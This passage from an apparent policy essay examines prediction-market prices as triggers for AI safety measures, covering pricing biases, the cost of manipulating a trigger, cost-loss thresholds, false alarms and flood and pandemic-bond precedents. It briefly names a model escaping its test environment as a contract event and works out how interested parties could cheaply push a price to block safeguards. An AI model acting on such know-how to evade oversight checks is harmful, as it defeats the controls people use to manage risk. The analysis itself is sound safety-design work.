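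For technology contracts, the closest category to AI, long shots lost about 20% whether the researchers weighted by contract or by money, but only the contract-weighted result was statistically significant. A 20% loss on a 5-cent contract means the true chance was about 4%. That difference could decide whether a 5% trigger activates the safeguards, but it hardly matters for a 40% trigger.

*Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) warns that a single calibration curve for a whole exchange can hide errors in opposite directions. Correcting the price of an AI contract therefore requires a record of AI contracts with about as much time left to run, and few of those have settled.

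### Insurance, fees and spreads

Some traders buy a contract because they would need the money if the event happened. Consider a software engineer who would lose half her wealth, counting future pay, if AI automated her job. In the model of logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her when she is half as rich. If she puts the chance at 20%, she will pay up to

(0.2 × 2) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8) ≈ 33 cents

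for the first contract, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim. Many buyers like her would push the price above what anyone believed. Someone whose savings are mostly in AI shares has the opposite need, because she wants a payment if AI disappoints, and her trades push the price down.

The Empiricrafting essay on AI markets reports little demand so far for insurance against AI's effects on jobs, so this bias is probably small today. It will grow if sponsored markets attract companies that want to insure themselves. A lasting gap between the market price and the forecast from an identically worded prediction poll may be a sign of the bias, though tied-up money can produce the same gap.

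Fees and spreads blur the price more than they bias it. Bürgi and colleagues show Kalshi's market on April 2025 inflation six days before the figure came out. A trader could buy "yes" on a rate above 0.3% for 32 cents, or "no" for 72 cents, which means that the best offer to buy "yes" was 28 cents. Kalshi also charges people who accept an existing offer

0.07 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

per contract, or about 1.5 cents at these prices. According to River Markets, traders who post offers now pay about a quarter of that. So accepting the "yes" offer made sense only for someone who believed at least 33.5%, and accepting the "no" offer only for someone who believed less than 26.6%. Anyone between could post an offer of her own and hope, but had no reason to accept either of those on the screen.

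The exchange still has to display one number. Kalshi shows the last trade, which here was 28 cents, and Polymarket usually shows the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest ask, which would have been 30. A developer with a 30% trigger would have acted under Polymarket's method but not under Kalshi's.

### Catastrophes that stop the winners collecting

The errors described so far all come from ordinary trading. A contract on a catastrophe also has the problem that, if the catastrophe happens, the winners may be dead or the exchange may no longer exist.

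A trader cares only about futures in which she can spend the money. Let *q* be the chance of the catastrophe and *c* the chance that winners can collect if it happens. The contract gives her usable money with probability *qc*, and the opposite contract does so with probability 1 − *q*. She can ignore the remaining futures, because neither contract is worth anything to her there. Leaving aside interest and appetite for risk, she is indifferent at a price of

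*qc* / (1 − *q* + *qc*)

If traders put the chance of catastrophe at 40% and think winners would have a one-in-four chance of collecting, the price is only 14 cents. They would have to put the chance of catastrophe at 73% for the price to reach 40 cents. For human extinction, the chance of collecting, *c*, is zero, so the price is also zero, however worried the traders are. Betting against extinction is safe because traders who turn out to be wrong will not be alive to bear the loss.

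Such a contract might still trade above zero. A speculator could buy at 2 cents, hoping to sell at 4 after some alarming news, so the price might even rise when the danger does. But it would reflect what she expects other speculators to pay, and no final settlement would correct it. The payout problem lowers the price, while tied-up money raises it, since few people want to lock away 95 cents for years to earn 5 by betting against the event. A price of 5 cents could therefore result from two large errors that offset each other.

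Less extreme disasters raise a milder version of the same problem. An AI attack on banks might freeze the exchange's accounts. Survivors would be poorer and might value a payout more, which would push the price up somewhat if they trusted the exchange to pay. Contracts on an earlier, survivable event, such as a model escaping its test environment, are better for a trigger.

### Does heavy trading make a price reliable?

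Clinton and Huang found no link between trading volume and accuracy in the last weeks of the 2024 election campaign. An analysis in Asterisk (2026) suggests that whether volume is linked to accuracy depends on how long a market runs. It was written by someone who runs a company that sells AI forecasts and so competes with these markets. He began with about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket and removed those on sports, cryptocurrency prices and other topics of no public use, which left 6,797 that could have informed somebody's decision.

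He compared prices with outcomes 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the total, those with more trading were more accurate. In shorter markets, trading volume had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy. He suggests that the busiest short markets may attract people seeking entertainment before they attract experts, or that a few people may account for most of the money in them.

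This is mildly encouraging for triggers, which need contracts that run for a year or more, but the trend is less encouraging. The median useful market drew $81,000 around the 2024 election and about $42,000 by early 2026, although the exchanges as a whole had grown enormously. Roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume was sports betting. Useful markets also stopped becoming more accurate after early 2025.

Market prices can miss badly when few people trade, as happened in Kalshi's early COVID-19 markets, which averaged about $8,000 each. Shortly before the Omicron variant arrived, one market gave a 3% chance that Germany would record more than 35,000 cases in a particular week, which it did. Events with a 3% chance do sometimes happen, so one miss is weak evidence that the price was wrong, but a warning about a risk like infectious disease would have been useful.

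Volume is also a poor measure of how firm the current price is, because it counts money that changed hands in the past. In the inflation market, which had plenty of trading, only $33.60 worth of "yes" contracts was available at 32 cents, and another $3,336 at 33 cents. Anyone can add up the offers on the screen to find what it would cost to move the price past a threshold.

### Paying people to trade

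A sponsor who wants a more trustworthy price can subsidise the market. The Empiricrafting essay proposes paying traders to post competitive offers, so the sponsor doesn't have to hold contracts. Polymarket already allows such payments. A commenter on the essay warns that a few large sponsors with similar views could produce a deep market and a narrow spread without adding any information.

The alternative is to fund an automated market maker that uses Hanson's formula, known as the market scoring rule. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) describes how it works. The sponsor announces an opening probability. Anyone may replace the current probability with her own, provided that she pays the score earned by the number she replaces and receives the score earned by hers. Under the logarithmic version, a trader who moves the probability from *p*₀ to *p*₁ ends up with

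*b* ln(*p*₁ / *p*₀) if the event happens, and *b* ln((1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)) if it doesn't.

These amounts can be negative. In practice, she buys contracts from the market maker, whose prices produce the same gains and losses. *b* is the liquidity setting.

Each trader pays off the previous one, so the sponsor covers only the difference between the last score and the first. Its loss on a contract that opens at 50% therefore can't exceed *b* ln 2, or about $693,000 if *b* is $1 million.

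*Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that such a subsidy goes to informed traders who correct out-of-date prices. A sponsor that sets the opening price carelessly pays traders for information it could have found in a survey. For example, if everyone already knows that a milestone has a 5% chance and the sponsor opens at 50%, the first traders to move the price down will share an average gain of about $495,000. Opening at 5% avoids this, but the sponsor could then lose up to $3 million if the event happens.

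*Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) points out that a higher *b* keeps small trades from moving the price but requires a larger subsidy. With *b* at $1 million, an honest expert who thinks a 30% price should be 40% has to stake $154,000 to move it there, which most experts can't do.

### What it would cost to move the price

The same arithmetic gives the cost of manipulating the price. Suppose a developer must delay a launch whenever the price is 20 cents or more, and the price is now 30 cents. Someone who wants the launch to go ahead could push the price down to 15 cents by buying about 887,000 contracts against the event. The table assumes that *b* is again $1 million, the true chance of the event is 30%, and nobody trades to push the price back up.

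| | Push from 30 to 15 cents | Push from 30 to 45 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | $693,000 | $241,000 |
| Result if the event happens | Lose $693,000 | Gain $405,000 |
| Result if it doesn't happen | Gain $194,000 | Lose $241,000 |
| Average loss | $72,000 | $47,000 |

To hold the price down, the manipulator needs $693,000 in cash, but she usually gets it back with a profit. Her average loss is only

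0.3 × $693,000 − 0.7 × $194,000 ≈ $72,000

If a month's delay would cost the developer $50 million, $72,000 is a trivial expense, and she could pay even less. *LOPMM* (2026) notes that under Hanson's rule the total cost depends only on where the price starts and ends. So if nobody else has traded, she can sell her contracts back after the launch and recover everything except fees and lost interest.

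Manipulation therefore becomes expensive when other traders reverse it. If they return the price to 30 cents, she has to push it down again, and each push costs her another $72,000 on average. Ten pushes would need about $6.9 million in stakes and lose her about $720,000, which would go to the traders who corrected the price. A larger subsidy also makes manipulation more expensive, but all these figures, including the sponsor's maximum loss, rise in proportion to *b*. Making the first push cost $7.2 million on average would expose the sponsor to a loss of up to $69 million.

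### Has manipulation worked?

Economists used to be fairly confident that other traders would undo any manipulation. In a 2006 laboratory study, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter promised some traders a bonus that depended on the median price. Those traders bid higher, but the others allowed for this when deciding which offers to accept, and prices were about as accurate as they were without the bonus.

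*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a model in which better-informed traders can profit from a manipulator who trades at bad prices. More people therefore take the trouble to become informed, and accuracy can improve. This requires people who can find out the truth and have the money to trade on it. For questions about an AI company's unreleased model, those people may all work for the company and be forbidden to trade.

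*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) later reported laboratory evidence against the view that markets withstand manipulation. Porter had also worked on the earlier study, so the disagreement is more about the conditions under which markets withstand manipulation than about schools of thought.

The best evidence from a working exchange comes from *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025). Rasooly and Rozzi chose 817 play-money markets on Manifold, many of them about AI, and randomly pushed each price up by five percentage points, pushed it down by five or left it alone. The two manipulated groups were therefore ten points apart right after the trades. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. More than half of the effect therefore lasted two months, although the study excluded any market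 that would have cost more than about $2 to move.

They think the pushes lasted partly because traders learn from the price. Someone who sees 35% where she expected 30% may conclude that another trader knows something she doesn't, and raise her own estimate. Two findings fit this explanation. When the same question was on Metaculus, where traders could see an independent forecast, prices recovered 47% of the way in a week, compared with 23% for other questions, though this difference was only weakly significant. Prices also recovered faster in markets with more traders, by 33% compared with 17% in markets with fewer.

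In a second experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi found that the effect persisted with real money. They traded in 110 Manifold markets whose currency people could exchange for dollars, and moved prices by four points at an average cost of $15.72. Prices in the two groups of markets still differed when the measurements ended about a week later. The markets typically had only a few dozen traders, and pushes this small may not arouse suspicion. The result therefore applies much more to thinly traded contracts on AI than to a heavily traded election contract.

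Simulations give an idea of how rich a manipulator would have to be. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, modelled 100 well-informed bettors and one "whale", a trader with far more money than the rest. The whale had to control about 40% of all the money before the price became noticeably worse. That sounds safe, but it depends on how the whale behaved. Smart and colleagues also show that the lasting error in the price is

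(whale's share of the money) × (gap between the whale's stated value and the truth)

The whale in that simulation traded as though the probability were only ten points above its true value, so with 40% of the money it moved the price by about four points. A manipulator can trade as though a 30% event were impossible. She would lower the price by nine points if she had 30% of the money, and to 15 cents if she had half. Half the money in a presidential election market is hundreds of millions of dollars, but a single employee could afford half the money in an AGI contract with about $9,000 of liquidity.

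Outsiders find manipulation hard to recognise, as the 2024 US election showed. A French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump through Polymarket and temporarily pushed up Trump's odds. Commentators worried that someone was trying to make Trump look like the favourite. Trump won and the bets were profitable, but the trading record looks the same whether the trader wanted to influence opinion or believed he knew better than the market. A safety team that saw a similar jump in its trigger contract would have to decide what to do before it learned which explanation was right.

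Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, found that the mere possibility of manipulation can lead to worse decisions. In their experiment, participants acting as managers relied too little on market prices when manipulators might be present, and chose worse policies as a result, even when nobody was manipulating. A binding trigger would remove some of the discretion to ignore a price. But executives who wanted to avoid an expensive pause could still claim that someone had manipulated the price, and that claim would be hard to disprove.

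### Who would gain from moving a safety trigger

With a published trigger, a manipulator knows exactly which price will cause which action, and when, whereas an election bettor who distorts a price has to hope that voters notice and change their behaviour.

The developer has the most obvious motive to keep the price low, but its investors, employees with shares, and customers waiting for the model have one too. Competitors gain if the price goes up, since a rival's delay gives them time to catch up. Campaigners who sincerely think the model is dangerous might also push the price up and consider the cost money well spent. A financial speculator doesn't have to care about AI. She could bet that the developer's shares will fall, push the contract over the threshold, and accept a loss on the contract in order to profit on the shares when the company announces a pause.

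The two sides won't necessarily cancel out. In the example above, pushing the price up by 15 cents takes about a third of the cash that pushing it down does, but the people who want a low price are few, rich and well organised, and they know more about the model than anyone trading against them. Banning the developer and its staff from trading would stop the most obvious attempts, but not those by investors or rivals, who can open accounts through other people.

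### Checks to run before relying on a price

None of these checks alone proves that a price is sound, but a developer could do all of them in an afternoon with public data.

1. **Work out which beliefs the price allows.** If positions pay no interest, traders who believe anything from 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 + *r*)ᵀ to *p*(1 + *r*)ᵀ will leave a price of *p* alone. With 4% available elsewhere, a price of 40 cents allows beliefs from 30% to 47% when four years remain, but only 38% to 42% when one year does. If the threshold is inside the range, the price can't show whether traders think the probability has crossed it.

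2. **Look at the offers as well as the headline number.** Note the best price on each side and the time of the last trade. Then add up what it would cost to push the price across the threshold, and compare that with what the richest interested party would gain.

3. **Test the price against related contracts.** A contract with a later deadline should not be cheaper than the same contract with an earlier one, and contracts on outcomes of which exactly one must happen should cost about $1 together. If the total for ten unlikely outcomes is well above what they could jointly deserve, long shots are probably overpriced.

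4. **Find a forecast that doesn't depend on the market.** A prediction poll or expert panel with the same resolution criteria is best. If it differs from the price by more than fees and tied-up money can explain, someone should find out why before anyone acts.

5. **See who holds the contracts.** Polymarket's public records show how much of each side belongs to the largest accounts. A single account with a third of the money is a reason to treat the price as one person's opinion.

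6. **Check what happened after past jumps.** A price that leaps on no news and stays there may reflect inside knowledge, or a push that nobody has bothered to reverse. Averaging over a week or a month helps against brief spikes, but in Rasooly and Rozzi's markets most of the push would have survived a 30-day average.

7. **Ask whether the winners would be paid.** If the event could close the exchange, freeze its accounts or kill its customers, a low price is no evidence that the risk is low.

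## Choosing the probability threshold and the response

A developer that trusts its probability estimate still has to choose the threshold at which to act. The examples so far have used arbitrary round numbers, such as 20% and 40%. The right threshold depends on how burdensome the response is and how much harm it prevents, and for many safeguards it is only a few per cent.

### The cost-loss rule

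Meteorologists have used the basic rule since the early twentieth century. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, describes someone who will lose an amount *L* if bad weather comes and who can protect herself completely by paying *C*. If the chance of bad weather is *p*, doing nothing costs her *pL* on average, while protection costs *C* whatever happens. She should therefore pay when

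*p* > *C* / *L*

For example, protection that costs a tenth of the loss is worth buying when the chance of the loss is above 10% (Palmer and Richardson, 2014, *Decisions, decisions…!*). If protection would only reduce the loss, *L* is the part it prevents.

Consider a developer that could spend $40 million on safeguards against AI-assisted cyberattacks. A major attack would do $2 billion of damage, and the safeguards would halve that without making the attack any less likely. They would prevent $1 billion of damage, so the threshold is

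$40 million / $1 billion = 4%

| Chance of an attack | Average cost without safeguards | Average cost with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $40 million | $60 million |
| 4% | $80 million | $80 million |
| 10% | $200 million | $140 million |

Thresholds this low are normal. Richardson cites estimates of 3% for drying raisins, 2% to 5% for protecting orchards, 1% to 12% for loading extra fuel onto aircraft and 12.5% for gritting winter roads. If the developer had chosen 50% because it sounded decisive, at a 49% chance of attack the developer would save $40 million and give up $490 million of expected protection.

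The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, and market prices are least reliable at low probabilities. If AI contracts are as overpriced as Kalshi's long shots, an event with a 4% chance trades at about 10 cents. A long-dated contract could stay even more overpriced, because betting against it ties up money until it settles. Richardson proposes correcting forecasts using their past record, but few AI contracts have settled, so a developer could make only a rough correction.

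A commitment that relies on a crowd's forecasts has to name the formula for combining them as well as the threshold. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) compares several such formulas, applying the cost-loss rule to sending doubtful answers for review. Four of the formulas lead to the same decision when the threshold is 50%, but at other thresholds the choice of formula can change the decision. The Good Judgment Project's formula, which pushes an average away from 50%, turns 4% into 0.8%. The plain average would have to reach about 11% before the adjusted figure reached 4%.

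### False alarms

When a well-calibrated trigger fires at exactly 4%, no attack follows 24 times in 25. The safeguards don't explain this, since in the example they only limit the damage. The trigger isn't faulty either, since firing it 25 times costs $1 billion and prevents, on average, $1 billion of damage. But to the people paying for it, it would look like a series of expensive mistakes. After ten firings, there would be a 66% chance that no attack had followed any of them.

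It would take a long time to settle the argument from the record of firings. Suppose a sceptic thinks the true chance of an attack is only 1% each time, which would make the safeguards a waste of money. The chance of 25 firings without an attack is 78% if she is right and 36% if the forecast of 4% is right. Such a run would favour her view by only about two to one, and by then the developer would have spent $1 billion.

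Studies disagree about whether people respond less to warnings after false alarms. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that 74% of US tornado warnings over five years were false alarms, and that people in counties with a higher false alarm rate were less likely to take shelter. It also cites an analysis by Simmons and Sutter in which a high rate made deaths and injuries 29% to 40% more likely. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no link between a county's false alarm rate and sheltering in the southeastern United States.

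The experimental evidence suggests that false alarms moderately reduce compliance. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes a study in which participants received advice on whether to salt icy roads. Raising the share of false alarms from 64% to 68% made them trust the advice less and follow it less often. At a 4% threshold, the share would be 96%, far above the range in any of these studies.

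A high share of false alarms can be worth accepting. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) used past seismic data to estimate what forecasts would have saved at several volcanoes. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, acting on the alerts would have cut losses by about 90% despite 40 false alarms, mainly because closing a trail costs little. The Ontake test included only one eruption. The alert threshold was 0.80, but only about one alert in 41 (roughly 2%) preceded an eruption, so 0.80 can't have been a calibrated probability.

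A developer can prepare people for false alarms by publishing the expected false-alarm rate before the trigger first fires. Each time it fires, the developer could also report what the forecast was, what the response cost and whether the event happened. Trainor and colleagues note that US forecasters have no way to tell the public that a warning was false, or why, and residents' impressions of the false-alarm rate bore no relation to the actual rate. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends transparency to reduce scepticism about warnings.

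### Extinction, and losses that fall on other people

The rule requires a monetary estimate of the loss. For human extinction, any plausible estimate makes the threshold almost zero. Ardid and colleagues cite official values for a human life of $2.7 million in New Zealand and $12.5 million in the United States. At the lower value, 8 billion lives are worth about $22 quadrillion. A pause in AI development that cost $100 billion and halved the probability of extinction would then be worthwhile if that probability were at least about one in 100,000 without the pause. The American value lowers this threshold to one in 500,000.

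No forecaster can tell a probability of one in 100,000 from one in 10,000, and a market price can't measure extinction risk. With thresholds this low, the developer would have to pause permanently, so the forecast would no longer affect the decision. The rule also minimises average cost over many decisions, but there would be no further decisions after extinction. Richardson's more general version accounts for risk aversion, but that lowers the threshold further.

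Pausing may also carry a risk of extinction, for example if it lets a less careful competitor take the lead. The same enormous loss then appears on both sides of the comparison, so the money hardly matters. The better choice is the one that leaves the lower chance of extinction, and a single probability crossing a threshold isn't enough to identify it.

Another problem is that the developer pays for safeguards that mostly protect other people. If only $80 million of the $1 billion loss would fall on the developer, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own threshold is 50%, while society's is 4%. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* similarly notes that the agency issuing a public warning and the people receiving it have different things at stake, and proposes a transparent rule with explicit losses. An AI developer could publish its estimates of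 the cost and the preventable loss alongside the threshold, so that outsiders can see whose losses it counted.

### When waiting teaches something

The cost-loss rule assumes that each decision is final, but a developer can often wait and learn more. Waiting may be worthwhile even when the probability is too low to justify giving up the project.

For example, a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would do $1 billion of irreversible harm, and cancelling the release would cost $300 million. Releasing it now has an expected cost of $100 million, so cancelling is not worthwhile. But if a three-month delay costs $20 million and would reveal whether the model is dangerous, the expected cost of waiting is only

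$20 million + 0.1 × $300 million = $50 million

Waiting is the best choice at any probability above about 3%, until the chance gets so high that the company should cancel outright.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) develops a general theory of this kind of decision. In the model, a firm learns about a technology by scaling it up and by letting time pass. Scaling up is irreversible, and waiting delays the benefits. The firm may also want to scale up too fast, because it doesn't bear all of the harm or captures an outsized share of the gains.

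They prove that a regulator can get the best worst-case result by capping how much the firm may scale up in each period and adjusting the cap as information arrives. The guarantee holds whatever extra information the firm has, and for any preferences of the kind they consider. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only such policy the regulator will never have reason to abandon midway. That matters for safety commitments, since a company that has just lost money on a false alarm will be tempted to drop its commitment.

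The theorem is about regulation and does not mention market triggers, but a forecast could help determine the cap. A rising probability would then slow development gradually rather than having to stop it at a single threshold. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be and who should set it. In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in, they wrote that the 2023 calls for a pause looked premature in hindsight.

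### Lead time

A safeguard that takes six months to build prevents nothing that happens in the first six months. What matters is therefore the chance that the event happens after the safeguard is ready, which a developer can estimate from two contracts with different deadlines. If *p*₁ is the probability of the event by the time the safeguard is ready and *p*₂ the probability by a later date, building it is worthwhile when

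(*p*₂ − *p*₁) × preventable loss > cost

Suppose work on the $40 million safeguards would run from 1 January to the end of June. If a contract for the end of June costs 3 cents and one for the end of December costs 8 cents, the difference is 5%, which is above the threshold. If they cost 6 and 9 cents, the difference is only 3%, even though the chance of an attack during the year is higher. In that case, most of the danger comes before the safeguards would be ready, and the developer needs something quicker, such as restricting access to the model.

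This calculation ignores attacks after December, which the safeguards would also make less harmful, so a developer should include later contracts if any exist. Subtracting one small price from another also makes the error larger relative to the result, so a gap of 5 cents means little if each contract has a spread of 4 cents.

The price of a contract with a fixed deadline tends to fall as the deadline approaches, because less time remains for the event to happen. If the risk is a steady 1% a month, a contract that expires on 31 December should cost about 11 cents in January and less than 4 cents by September. A 4% trigger would switch off in the autumn although nothing had become safer. The developer therefore needs a forecast that always covers the same length of time, so it has to move to contracts with later deadlines as time passes.

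That interval has to be long enough to confirm the signal and approve the response, as well as to build the safeguard. The software-task forecast in the back-test gave only 18 days' warning.

### A flood forecast that released money early

Aid agencies already use forecast triggers. In 2020 the UN tried one for monsoon floods on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh, and the United Nations' *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020) describes the plan. An emergency fund set aside $5.34 million in advance, and the trigger had two stages:

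- **Readiness:** ten days ahead, a forecast gives more than a 50% chance that the river's flow will pass 100,000 cubic metres a second over three days, as it does about once in five years. Agencies can then spend money on preparation, such as choosing which households to help.
- **Action:** five days ahead, a second forecast predicts that the water will rise 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. Agencies can then spend the rest.

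On 4 July the first forecast crossed its threshold and the fund released $5.2 million, according to the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data. UN-SPIDER, a UN programme that provides satellite information for disaster response, reports that the forecast predicted severe flooding between 14 and 16 July. Aid workers began distributing help after the second forecast on 11 July, about three days before the flooding predicted by the first. The plan was to send 61,500 poor households $53 each by mobile phone, along with animal feed, storage for tools and seeds, and health supplies. The UN kept the scheme, and ReliefWeb reports that the scheme released aid four days before a flood in July 2024.

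Using two stages gives the agencies more time to prepare. The earlier forecast is less certain, but it only commits them to preparing. In past data, both stages were triggered in 40% of cases, only the readiness stage in 30%, and only the action stage in the remaining 30%. The planners allowed for cases with no earlier warning by letting the second forecast release the money on its own.

A developer could copy this structure by reserving engineers and computing power at a low probability and starting the expensive work at a higher one. But the UN can check its forecasts against years of river data, and a false alarm still gives a poor family $53, whereas much of what a developer spends on a false alarm would be wasted.

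### Pandemic bonds that paid late

After the 2014 Ebola outbreak, the World Bank set up a scheme to send money quickly to poor countries during epidemics. Part of it was insurance, which the bank bought by selling bonds to investors and making similar contracts with insurers. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), a COVID-19 payment required at least 250 cases, at least 250 deaths in eligible countries, 20 or more deaths in each of at least two countries, and exponential growth in cases. At least 12 weeks also had to have passed since the outbreak began.

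| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 March | The outbreak passes the 12-week mark. |
| 31 March | The week begins in which cases first grow fast enough, though nobody can confirm this yet. |
| 9 April | The independent firm that applies the rules finds that the growth condition is still unmet. |
| 16 April | The firm reports that growth has met the condition, using data up to 13 April. |
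| 27 April | The scheme's board divides $195.84 million among 64 countries. |
| 30 September | All of the money has reached them by this date. |

The date for the 12-week mark comes from Artemis, an insurance trade publication. Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank’s pandemic bonds* (2020) notes that COVID-19 had killed more than 100,000 people worldwide by the time the growth test failed in April.

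The World Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 0.62% of reported cases when the conditions were met, so in that sense the money came early for them. But the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank’s Early Support to Addressing COVID-19* describes the funding as "small and not rapid".

The opinion article *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back*, published by Devex, blames the scheme's late payout on the decision to wait for certainty. The scheme could have been designed to pay early and sometimes overreact, but it required seven conditions to hold at once. Each condition protected investors from paying for a small outbreak but could also delay the money. Unlike the UN's flood trigger, the scheme's trigger relied on deaths and cases that had already occurred. An AI commitment that waited for confirmed damage and two independent reports might be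 just as hard to dispute, but it might also take effect just as late.

### Keeping noise from firing the trigger

The simplest way for a developer to make a trigger less sensitive to random trading is to average the price over several days. Suppose the trigger is set at 40 cents and the price should be 30 cents, but random trading pushes it off by a different amount each day, with a standard deviation of 5 cents. The price has about a 2% chance of passing 40 cents on any one day, so a trigger based on daily prices would almost certainly fire by mistake within a year. A seven-day average has a standard deviation of less than 2 cents, so it would hardly ever reach 40.

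Averaging delays the response to real news. If the price jumps from 20 to 60 cents and stays there, a seven-day average passes 40 cents on the fourth day, and a 30-day average on the sixteenth. Averaging also helps less when errors persist, as the deliberate price pushes on Manifold did. A week's delay matters little for a safeguard that takes six months to build, but it is too long for shutting off a model that is already helping attackers.

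The developer could also require a market and an expert panel to agree. Imagine that each crosses the threshold before 80% of real dangers and during 20% of harmless periods, and that their errors are independent:

| The trigger fires when | Real dangers caught | False alarms in harmless periods |
|---|---|---|
| The market crosses | 80% | 20% |
| Both cross | 64% | 4% |
| Either crosses | 96% | 36% |

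In practice, traders read the panel's reports and both groups read the same news, so requiring agreement would remove fewer false alarms than this. Whether to require agreement depends on the response. For the $40 million safeguards, a miss costs 24 times as much as a false alarm, so acting when either source crosses the threshold is cheaper than waiting for both if more than 4% of periods are dangerous. The case for requiring both is stronger when the response is an expensive pause. The panel also needs to be quick, because a survey published every few months would delay the response. The developer could pay its panel to answer within a week whenever the market crosses the threshold.

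The trigger also needs a rule for switching the safeguards off. If they start above 4% and stop below it, a price that wavers between 3.5 and 4.5 cents will start and stop them repeatedly. A lower threshold for stopping prevents this, and the cost-loss rule gives one. If the safeguards cost $40 million to set up and $10 million a year to run, keeping them for another year is worthwhile as long as the chance of an attack that year is above 1%. Abaluck's rule for resuming work also requires the forecast to stay low for a fixed time.

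### Graded responses

Different responses have different costs, so each should have its own threshold. In the illustration below, the developer adds each response to the ones above it:

| Response | Added cost | Further damage prevented if an attack happens | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra testing | $1 million | $100 million | 1% |
| Safeguards | $40 million | $1 billion | 4% |
| Pause | $180 million | $600 million | 30% |

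The developer should judge the pause by what it adds to the safeguards, which can be adopted without it. Together the three responses cost $221 million and prevent $1.7 billion of damage, which suggests a threshold of 13% if the whole package is compared with doing nothing. That threshold is too low for the pause, because most of the benefit comes from the safeguards, and between 13% and 30% the pause costs more than it adds.

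*Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, a 2026 essay from the forecasting group Sentinel, proposes something similar for funders. A donor might promise $100 million if an AI-enabled cyberattack causes more than $1 billion in damage. The donor could also release money when a trusted forecast of such an attack reaches 5%, 50% and 75%, so that it arrives before the attack. The essay argues that this lets donors cover threats they don't believe in, since a donor who is sure the attack will never happen expects to pay little.

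A calibrated forecast now at 2% has at most a 4% chance of reaching 50%. Half of the forecasts that reach 50% come true, so if more than 4% got there, the event would happen in more than 2% of cases. By the same reasoning, the forecast has at most a 40% chance of reaching 5% and at most a 2.7% chance of reaching 75%. If the donor released $20 million at 5%, $30 million at 50% and $50 million at 75%, the average payment would be no more than about $10.5 million.

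A donor who leaves $80 million for the later steps is unlikely to release it early, and at 75% there may be no time to spend it well. Slow work, such as repairing old software, therefore belongs at the 5% step. An attack can also come while the forecast is still at 3%, or take a form that nobody wrote a question about. The essay acknowledges this last problem and suggests also paying for general emergency capacity, which a donor can use against a threat that no forecaster listed.

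### Automatic action or a published review

A trigger can require the response automatically, or it can require only a review, in which the developer has to decide what to do and publish its reasons. An automatic trigger is easy to check and gives executives no chance to explain away an inconvenient number. If the average price passes the threshold on Tuesday and the safeguards don't start on Wednesday, the developer has broken its promise.

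But an automatic trigger will act on a price that someone has manipulated, or that moved because of a dispute over the contract's wording. It also gives manipulators more to gain. In the earlier example, a rival could push the price up by 15 cents at an average loss of $47,000. That loss would be well worth it to delay a competitor's launch by a month, but not just to make the competitor hold a meeting.

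The people conducting a review may be the ones who would lose from a pause. US intelligence agencies sponsored crowd forecasts for a decade and still struggled to use them, even though no product launch was at stake. A developer could reduce this conflict of interest by making the pause the default, so that it would take effect 14 days after the price crossed the threshold unless an outside panel published reasons to stop it. Extra testing is cheap and easy to reverse, so it could start automatically.

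The UN's flood plan comes close to this arrangement. Officials had approved the funding in advance, and agencies could start work as soon as the forecast crossed the threshold. The UN's coordinator in Bangladesh could call a meeting, but the aid didn't have to wait for one.

The pandemic bonds had the opposite fault. The bank and the investors had to accept the firm's rulings on whether the outbreak met the conditions, so the insurance could not pay earlier even though the pandemic was obvious. A safety commitment should therefore state that the developer will act no later than when the threshold is reached, and may act sooner for any other good reason.

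## What happens when acting on a forecast changes the forecast event

The cost-loss rule takes the probability of an incident as given. This worked in the earlier example because the safeguards limited the damage from a cyberattack without making one less likely. But developers adopt many safeguards to prevent incidents. If traders expect such safeguards to start and work, they will pay less for a contract on the incident, and the lower price may keep the safeguards from starting.

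### A trigger that no price can satisfy

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a developer's model causes a serious incident within a year. The chance of an incident is 30% without safeguards and 5% with them. The developer has promised to start the safeguards if the price reaches 20 cents, and traders know all of this.

| What traders expect | Price | What the promise then requires |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 5 cents | No safeguards |
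| No safeguards | 30 cents | Safeguards |

Traders are wrong in both rows, so no price is consistent with a developer that is certain to keep its promise.

An uncertain response can restore consistency. If the safeguards start with probability *s*, the price in cents should be

5*s* + 30(1 − *s*)

which is 20 when *s* is 0.4. The developer could announce that at 20 cents it will draw lots and start the safeguards 40% of the time. Traders would then have good reason to pay exactly 20 cents.

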